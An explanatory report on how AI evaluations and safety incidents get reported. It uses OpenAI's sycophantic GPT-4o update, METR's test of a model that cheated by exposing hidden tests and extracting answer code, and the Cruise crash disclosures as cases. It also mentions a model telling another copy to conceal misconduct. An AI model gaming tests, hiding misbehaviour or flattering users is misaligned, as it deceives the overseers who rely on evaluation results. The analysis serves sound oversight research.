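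Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same people could reach the opposite decision about the next model, and outsiders would again have to rely on their description of the tests. The Next Web reports that OpenAI named Jain interim head of safety systems in a reorganisation that put the safety teams under a research executive. OpenAI's chief research officer defended integrating safety work with model development. Integration may help safety staff influence a model earlier, but it also makes them less independent of the people who build it.

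### The GPT-4o decision file, rewritten

OpenAI has not published the documents its approvers used in April 2025. The middle column below is based on OpenAI's second account. The right-hand column uses invented examples and figures to show what a better file might have contained.

| Part of the file | What OpenAI's account describes | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results | Good offline tests; trial users liked the update | The same results, with every test listed, and a note that the trial measured user approval, which the update was trained to increase |
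| Untested behaviours | None mentioned | Sycophancy: the Model Spec discourages it, and no launch test covers it |
| Dissent | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Tester A, by name: "It praised a plan to quit a job without savings in 6 of 10 chats. The current version did so in 1. Hold the launch." |
| Result that stops the launch | None mentioned for sycophancy | Give the model 200 quarrels, each told once from either side. The current version tells both sides they are right in 24. Stop if the new version does so in more than 34. |
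| Decision | "We" decided to launch | The approver, by name: "Hold until the quarrel test is done." |

The two sides of a quarrel cannot both be wholly right, so a model that agrees with each of them is probably responding to the person who is asking. The quarrel test therefore works without anyone deciding who was right. Because some quarrels do have fault on both sides, the test compares the new version with the current one. The team has to set the limit of 34 before seeing the result, and the limit has to allow for chance differences between runs.

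A list of untested behaviours could be endless. A developer can keep it manageable by listing only those of its own rules for the model that no launch test covers. This would have identified sycophancy as untested in 2025, but it would miss any kind of failure that nobody had thought to forbid.

Tester A's note is more useful than a feeling that something is off, because another person can repeat the ten chats. Ten chats is a small sample, but 6 against 1 is a good reason to run a proper test. The approver can still overrule Tester A, but has to do it under their own name and give a reason, which makes it harder for a warning in the tester's notes to be left out of the meeting.

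If dissent is recorded under testers' names, those who expect to suffer for it will write something milder or nothing. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the three warned that this could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot settle who is right. Even if OpenAI's explanation is true, a tester's willingness to sign a dissent will depend on what that tester believes about the dismissals. As a safeguard, testers could file their dissent with someone outside the launch team, who would pass the reasons to the approver and keep the name on record.

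Time pressure can have a similar effect, because a tester with a half-formed worry needs time to find its cause. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for those launches, left OpenAI and complained that its sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

### Safety cases and contrary evidence

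Developers could base a fuller approval file on the safety case, a kind of document that safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, such as "this model will not act outside its instructions", and sets out the evidence and reasoning that support it.

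A safety case has an advantage over a list of test scores, because readers can see which claims lack evidence. If the GPT-4o update had required a safety case with the claim "this update does not flatter users", someone would have noticed that no test addressed it. But a safety case is an argument for a conclusion that its author usually wants to reach. The author can choose favourable evidence as easily as in a launch memo, unless the rules also require the evidence against the claim.

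On 29 September 2026, the day after it confirmed the Astra decision, OpenAI published guidelines for safe reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, the guidelines cover this training but not how the model is later used inside or outside the company. If they had applied in 2025, they could have covered the new thumbs-up signal but not the decision to launch the update.

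The guidelines make some room for contrary evidence. According to thezvi, they include stress tests for worst cases, a section on remaining risks, approval by named senior posts, and an item headed "Dissents (pre-mortems)". The Indian Express also reports thresholds that block further work, based on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and tries to explain why. This can bring out worries that people would otherwise keep to themselves, but a team could complete one without recording that a particular tester had opposed the training run. Neither summary includes a duty to list every test and its result, which would be the most direct protection against selective reporting.

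By November 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" examine these decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

Contrary evidence may come more reliably from people who did not write the safety case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developer. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information,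 but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal weakens its conclusions.

The newsletter welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can publish what its assessors learn from OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that evidence was missing but not what an employee had said.

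## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol: one evaluation, three results

Even an outside evaluator with no stake in a launch has to decide how to count its results, and that decision can greatly change the answer. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, before its release. On 26 June 2026 it published three estimates of the model's ability: about 11 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours (METR, 2026). All three came from the same test and differ only in how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

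### How METR measures a time horizon

The hours refer to the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They do not measure how long the model works. METR explains in its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

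METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the horizon, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h. On this curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor.

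The task set, which METR (2026) enlarged in January, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just 5 of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

A model's time horizon is hard to estimate unless the model fails a good number of the longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR's 12-hour estimate of its horizon had an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

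### Three ways to count a run with cheating

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, although it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

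As a simplified example, suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks without cheating. In 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 45, cheats in 22 and fails in 33. The time horizon given by METR's curve through these two points depends heavily on how one treats the 22 cheating runs.

| Runs with cheating | Success on 16-hour tasks (invented) | Horizon (invented) | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
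|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45 of 100 | 11 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 45 of 78 | 36 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 67 of 100 | 290 hours | Over 270 hours | None given |

In the example, moving 22 runs from one column to another makes the horizon about 26 times longer. When the success rate falls slowly with task length, the curve crosses 50 percent far beyond the longest tasks tested, and a small change in its slope moves the crossing point a long way.

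METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and any run with undetected cheating still counts as a success. Discarding the cheating runs can make a model look more capable than it is. If it cheats most often on tasks it cannot otherwise do, most of the discarded runs would have been failures. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting the cheating runs as successes credits the model with finding answers that it was supposed to work out.

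METR considered none of the three figures robust. Even the lowest has an interval that extends well past 16 hours.

### What an approver would conclude from one figure

An approver who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would probably think Sol unremarkable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An approver who saw only the 270-hour figure, nearly seven working weeks, might delay the launch to prepare for a huge jump in ability. The 71-hour figure is nearly two working weeks, but the interval around it reaches 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work, so the data give no useful upper limit.

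Which figure is favourable depends on the audience. A developer who wants to impress customers would choose 270 hours. One who wants to avoid extra safeguards would choose 11.3 hours, and could truthfully add that it came from the evaluator's standard method. An approver who saw any of these figures alone would not learn how often the model had cheated, which may matter more in deciding whether to give it wider permissions.

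METR still drew a conclusion about risk from other evidence. Based on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It did not believe that Sol reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI went further in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, and stated that Sol did not reach even the lower level, "High". METR's judgement does not confirm this.

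OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

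### Later measurements

As of August 2026, METR had not added Sol to its tracker, where it publishes only estimates it is confident in. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks should raise the upper limit of what METR can measure, but evaluators still have to decide how to count a run in which the model cheats.

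Some later models appear to cheat less. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the start-up Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate can mean that a model has stopped cheating or has learned to hide it. METR raised this worry in June, saying it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which a model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct.

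### No failures in 100 runs

An approver can learn almost nothing from a 50 percent horizon about rare failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files once in 200 tasks. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But an evaluator can test for one kind of failure many times and report which failure rates the results rule out.

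Suppose an agent completes 100 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.03. So at 95 percent confidence, the record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit.

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
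|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A report that gives the failure rate as "0 percent" is therefore misleading. Writing "No failures in 100 runs, so the rate could be as high as 3 percent" takes one line and lets the approver work out what that rate would mean at the planned scale. If 300 deleted folders a day would be unacceptable, 100 clean runs are not enough to justify approval.

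The calculation requires independent runs, and repeated runs of one task are usually not independent. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent, given tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. The result varied between runs only on the remaining third. If an evaluator runs ten tasks ten times each, and every task always gives the same result, the 100 runs contain only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is 26 percent instead of 3. A report should therefore give the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs.

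### Runs excluded as technical faults

Now suppose that 4 of the 100 runs failed, and the team excluded them because it blamed the test machine. The report says "no failures in 96 valid runs", which gives an upper limit of about 3 percent. With the four runs restored, the failure rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 10 percent. (At the lower end of this interval, four or more failures would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the upper end, four or fewer would.)

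The approver might ask about an odd total like 96. But if the team reruns the four tests and they pass, it can report "no failures in 100 runs", and the approver cannot tell that anything is missing.

The team may be right about the test machine. But people who decide on exclusions after seeing the results tend to investigate failures and leave passes alone. If a fault can cause both false passes and false failures, they will remove the false failures and keep the false passes. They can also try different explanations until one fits, much as a developer can choose among private variants on Chatbot Arena.

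A rule written before the test prevents much of this. For example, the team could exclude any run, passed or failed, in which the machine's log shows that it lost power or its network connection before the agent finished. A person who cannot see the results should apply the rule. A crash caused by the agent using up the memory would count as a failure, since it could happen to a customer too.

The report should then give the number of exclusions, the reason for each, and the result with and without them. If two of the four failures met the rule, it could read: "Of 100 runs, 4 failed. We excluded 2 of these under our rule, which leaves 2 failures in 98 runs (2 percent, interval 0.2 to 7). If we include them, the rate is 4 percent (interval 1 to 10)." An approver who distrusts the exclusions can use the 4 percent figure.

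METR did much of this for Sol. It already had a rule for cheating, under which the main estimate was 11.3 hours, and it showed how the estimate changed under two other rules. Under its standard procedure, several people check every run that software or staff flag as suspicious. But METR did not publish how many runs it reclassified, so readers can tell that the treatment of cheating greatly affected the estimate, but not how much cheating there was.

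### What a confidence interval does not cover

METR's intervals describe sampling error, meaning how much an estimate might change with a different sample of similar tasks and runs. They do not cover doubts about whether the test measures the right thing. Sol's results show this unusually clearly, because the interval for the first estimate ends at 40 hours and the third estimate is above 270. More runs would narrow the first interval but would not settle how to count cheating.

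Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also raises doubts about the scale itself. He reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

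Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks differ from real work because METR scores them automatically, they involve no other people or agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. He also considers the sample of human testers too small and biased. METR acknowledges the differences from real work, and adds that its human times reflect people new to a project, who take longer than those who know it.

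Data from inside AI companies suggest that these differences matter. A model with an 11-hour horizon should complete well over half of three-hour tasks. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents succeeded on only 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some kinds of code.

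Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such company data with projections from METR's measurements. By his adjusted figures, agents at OpenAI reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, while the projected task length is 33 times longer. The size of this gap is uncertain because the companies and METR estimate human time differently, and a task that takes an expert an hour may take a newcomer much longer. Even so, an approver should not use a model's time horizon to predict how well it will do in a particular workplace.

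An evaluation report should therefore separate sampling error from doubts about validity. It can express sampling error as an interval. For validity, it has to describe how the test differs from the intended use and, where the choice of scoring rule matters, show the result under other reasonable rules.

### What reporting standards require

Several groups have proposed standard forms for such reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to state their justifications, assumptions and limitations, along with six kinds of context, including who they are, what access they had and who paid them. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's test results. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, combine existing records of tests and flag what is missing.

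Canada's industry department, ISED, has also published advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is part of a series by members of an international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies.

| Standard | Failures | Excluded runs | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues | Covered only as part of limitations | No heading of their own | Described in words, under limitations |
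| EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues | Safety scores, outside risk assessments and a procedure for challenging claims | No field in the completed examples | No field in the completed examples |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Flags missing documentation, not missing tests | Leaves advance commitments to preregistration, with a field for a link | Flags scores that differ by more than 5 percent, without allowing for chance |
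| Network guidance, from ISED | Limitations and possible sources of error | No explicit rule | Confidence intervals in almost all evaluations |

The network's guidance is the strongest on uncertainty. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the interval is 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. None of the four standards clearly requires a count of excluded runs, so an evaluator could follow any of them, exclude four failed runs, and report no failures.

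EvalCards make some gaps visible. The example card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, has "N.A." in every field for safety results. But a reader cannot tell whether the developer ran no safety tests or ran some and kept the results private. Investors in Dye's model could not tell these two cases apart either. A better form would have separate entries for "not tested" and "tested, not reported".

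Actual reports fall well short of these standards. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and scored each item from 0 (absent) to 2 (thorough). The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and lowest on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15).

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the published results they collected lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, they had results from both the developer and an outside party. The outside parties reported 16.6 percent of these settings on average, and the developers reported none. None of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a preregistration, where a reader would look for an exclusion rule written in advance.

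When several organisations reported a score for the same test, the scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half of the cases (94 of 181). Some of these differences may be due to chance. If two evaluators each ask a different set of 100 questions to a model that gets 83 percent right on average, their scores will be more than 5 points apart about 30 percent of the time.

### Details that evaluators should withhold

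Full publication can do harm, and ISED's guidance lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold. Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks can contain dangerous instructions. A detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would help others do the same. If developers train later models on published test questions, those questions no longer measure much. The guidance calls this withholding "selective disclosure". It differs from selective reporting because evaluators withhold details for the danger they pose, regardless of how favourable the result is.

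An evaluator can usually withhold these details and still report the numbers. ISED suggests describing how the dataset was made and checked, perhaps with harmless sample questions, and sharing more with governments and the developer than with the public. A public report could state that testers got past a model's safeguards in 4 of 100 attempts and excluded two further attempts under a rule set beforehand, without describing the method. Sometimes even a count is risky, because attackers could learn what to try from a high success rate for one named technique. The evaluator can then report a single combined figure for several techniques.

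The hard cases are omissions that serve both security and commercial interest. On 5 November 2026, METR reported on its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because it could help other developers advance faster. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the removed material included the analysis of what might slow this progress. Naam calls the removals irresponsible because the public needs the data to judge the risk for itself.

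Anthropic's reason is serious if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the same data would have helped its competitors. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

METR could still publish its main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also disclosed that most of the key evidence was missing and that readers therefore had to trust its judgement more than they should. An approver with legal powers, such as a regulator, should not accept this as enough. It can ask to see the removed evidence in confidence, and can require the public version to state why each piece was removed and whether the missing material supports or weakens the conclusion.

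## Cruise in 2023: an incomplete account given to regulators

A regulator can use its legal powers to demand missing evidence only if it knows that something is missing. On 3 October 2023 Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), briefed several public bodies about a crash the night before. Its staff explained that another driver had caused the crash, but they did not volunteer in any of the briefings that Cruise's car had then dragged a woman injured in the crash about 20 feet.

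The fullest account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate. Cruise released the firm's report in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators.

### The crash

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her in front of the driverless Cruise car, which hit her, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it drove on with her underneath, reached 7.7 miles per hour, and stopped again about 20 feet further on.

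Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to two errors. The software registered the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, not because it had detected a person.

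Exponent thought that the car might have been unable to avoid hitting the woman, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. This conclusion was fairly favourable to Cruise, but the car then drove on, which was damning because an attentive human would not have done so.

### What staff knew and what they told officials

At 3:45 am Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, reported the second movement in a chat channel with 77 employees. When a colleague asked whether the woman had been under the car as it moved, he replied "I believe so". Staff then discussed the dragging at two meetings, at 6:00 and 6:45, which 109 people attended in total. By 6:28 they also had the car's 45-second video of the dragging.

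Later that morning, a team prepared to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to notes from that preparation, the deputy general counsel considered the movement the "Biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about the movement, but did not plan to raise it. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself".

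| Public body | Briefing on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed before the dragging, and nobody mentioned it | The same afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: most Cruise staff present recall playing the full video over a bad connection, while the DMV recalls one that ended at the first stop. Nobody mentioned the dragging | 13 October |
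| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging. Cruise's caller says he offered the video, and the commission's analyst denies it | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The video played without trouble, officials asked about the movement, and Cruise confirmed it | Watched it several times at the briefing |

The city briefing shows that the video could convey the dragging when it played properly. Two of the Cruise employees there were watching it for the first time, and one described the moment the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning". But Cruise's plan depended on a working internet connection, on officials watching distressing footage to the end, and on someone then asking the right question. Staff recall that at the DMV briefing the picture froze and some officials looked away in shock.

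Cruise's lawyers knew that the plan to rely on the video had failed with NHTSA. One of them wrote afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Telling regulators that the car had moved again would have solved the problem, but nobody did so at the DMV briefing half an hour later.

It is still uncertain which video the DMV saw at the 3 October meeting, because an examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. According to Cruise staff, a DMV official who was shown different footage on 13 October asked for the nine-camera view from the earlier meeting. This suggests that Cruise at least started the full video on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel pointed out, however, that the dispute is beside the point because Cruise never told the DMV about the dragging.

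Cruise's communications staff told reporters that the car had stopped completely right after hitting the woman. They believed this when they drafted the statement, but they kept giving it to reporters well into the afternoon, after senior members of the team had learned that it was false.

### What the written reports omitted

Cruise also had to report the crash in writing. Since 2021, a standing general order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Under the version in force in 2023, a company had to report if the system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash that caused injury or property damage. NHTSA's September 2024 *Consent Order* with Cruise gives the deadlines. The first report was due within one day of the company learning of the crash, and an update was due on the tenth day. If the company later learned anything material,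 it had to file another update by the fifteenth of the following month. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

A paralegal drafted the one-day report, and he says he did not know about the dragging. He sent the draft to three people for approval, including the deputy general counsel who had called the car's movement the biggest issue. Someone changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody added a mention of the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 pm, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video.

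For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news, particularly about the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal took this to mean there was no news of any kind and reported that there were no updates. Cruise's rules did not require anyone to check that decision. Cruise did not file a report that mentioned the dragging until 3 November, after GM pressed for it.

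Some Cruise staff believed the form covered only the collision itself, and one lawyer argued that its purpose was just to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the form's words "post-crash details".

Cruise could have given an accurate first report without waiting for Exponent's analysis by adding, "After stopping, the car drove forward about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath. We do not yet know why." A one-day deadline is workable if companies may say that they don't yet know the cause. This also matters for laws that require frontier AI developers to report incidents.

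### The permit to operate

The California DMV needed the missing fact to decide whether Cruise could keep running cars without drivers in the state. The DMV issues the permits and can suspend one if it finds the vehicles unsafe for the public. Software that drives on with a person under the car is strong evidence against Cruise's cars, because the same thing could happen with any car in the fleet. The collision alone would have been weak evidence, since another driver caused it. Cruise recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems in November 2023 and developed a software update that would have kept the car still.

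On 3 October Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Their view was arguable, but the DMV had the power to overrule them and did not know that the question had come up. The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices that day, for a visit originally arranged to discuss expanding the fleet.

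The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, Cruise could still test with a safety driver. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended the public service on the grounds that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The cars had stayed in service for three weeks after Cruise's leaders learned of the dragging that led to the suspension.

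### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Senior staff were preoccupied with early news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise's car for the first impact. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within three hours of the briefing and showed it to city officials, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

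This argument makes a plan to conceal the video unlikely, but it does not explain why Cruise stayed silent once staff suspected that the DMV had missed the dragging. One interviewee recalled hearing that an employee at the briefing had said "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replied that relief afterwards does not prove an intent to deceive beforehand. That is a fair point about the briefing, but it is a weaker defense of Cruise's silence in the ten days before it gave the DMV the video.

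NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports, though the consent order makes no finding about intent. Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports that the company admitted the charge under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors do not pursue the charge as long as the company meets their conditions.

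Neither account is conclusive. Cruise and GM paid for the first, and Cruise made its admission in a deal that spared it a trial. The prosecutors did not say in their announcement which employee had the intent, and the paralegal says he knew nothing. But the DMV lacked the same information whether Cruise's staff meant to mislead it or were disorganised, so a reporting rule has to work in both cases. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve every crash report, and that Cruise amend reports as it learns more.

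NHTSA announced its penalty on 30 September 2024 (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*), and the criminal settlement came on 14 November (Shepardson, 2024, *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*).

| Date | Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of both driverless permits |
| 5 January 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise offers $75,000 to settle a claim that it withheld information for 15 days |
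| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and two years of regular safety reports, which NHTSA could extend by a year |
| 14 November 2024 | U.S. Attorney's Office | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement |

Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports to NHTSA and added missing details to four of them.

### Crash reporting since 2025

NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order in April 2025, effective 16 June. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the basic structure stayed the same but some duties became much lighter. The deadline for reporting serious crashes went from one day to five. Companies no longer have to report some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). In June 2026 NHTSA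 was still publishing its crash data in the 2025 amendment's format.

Five days would have given Cruise time to find out what its own engineers knew, but NHTSA would also have learned it later if the company had used all five. The $1,000 threshold removes many trivial scrapes. It also makes crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare, because a company's count can fall without its cars driving any better.

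NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep parts of them confidential. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) lists the three items for which the earlier order allowed this: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA sees all three. The narrative is where Cruise should have reported the dragging, and without it an outsider learns that a crash happened but little about what the car did.

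Tesla has relied on this confidentiality. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld details of Tesla's crash reports, and in 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep them secret, arguing that competitors could use them to judge successive versions of its software. That risk may be real, but the details would also help the public judge whether the software is getting safer.

### Why crash counts need miles

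Even complete crash reports do not show a fleet's crash rate unless its mileage is also known. Suppose one fleet has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million. The second fleet has fewer crashes, but its rate is 10 per million miles, five times the first fleet's rate of 2. NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so readers of its data cannot calculate either rate. The consent order required mileage reports only from Cruise, broken down by postal district and by whether a safety driver was on board.

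Cruise described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Reporting the mileage makes it possible to calculate an injury rate, but a rate based on one event is very imprecise. If such injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent interval runs from about one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000. The mileage also covers all of Cruise's driving, not only the miles driven without a human on board.

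Waymo and Cruise were the two companies authorised to run driverless cars in San Francisco in August 2023, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city alongside its crash data, so readers can calculate its crash rates themselves. A fair comparison with human drivers still requires the same kinds of road and the same definition of a crash, because people often do not report minor bumps that a driverless car's sensors record.

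## Medical AI devices: approving changes and collecting adverse events

The FDA regulates medical devices, including AI software such as programs that look for abnormalities in X-rays. The agency can learn about failures in this software when a company asks permission to sell or change it, or later, when someone reports that it may have harmed a patient. In both cases, the agency relies heavily on what the company chooses or is required to tell it.

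Companies want to change AI software often, because new data can improve a model. But they must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily have that effect. The FDA offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

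The FDA published the first final guidance on these plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024 and the current version in August 2025. The current version keeps the same three parts and the same four components of the test protocol (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). It also explains when a change still needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

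### The three parts of a plan

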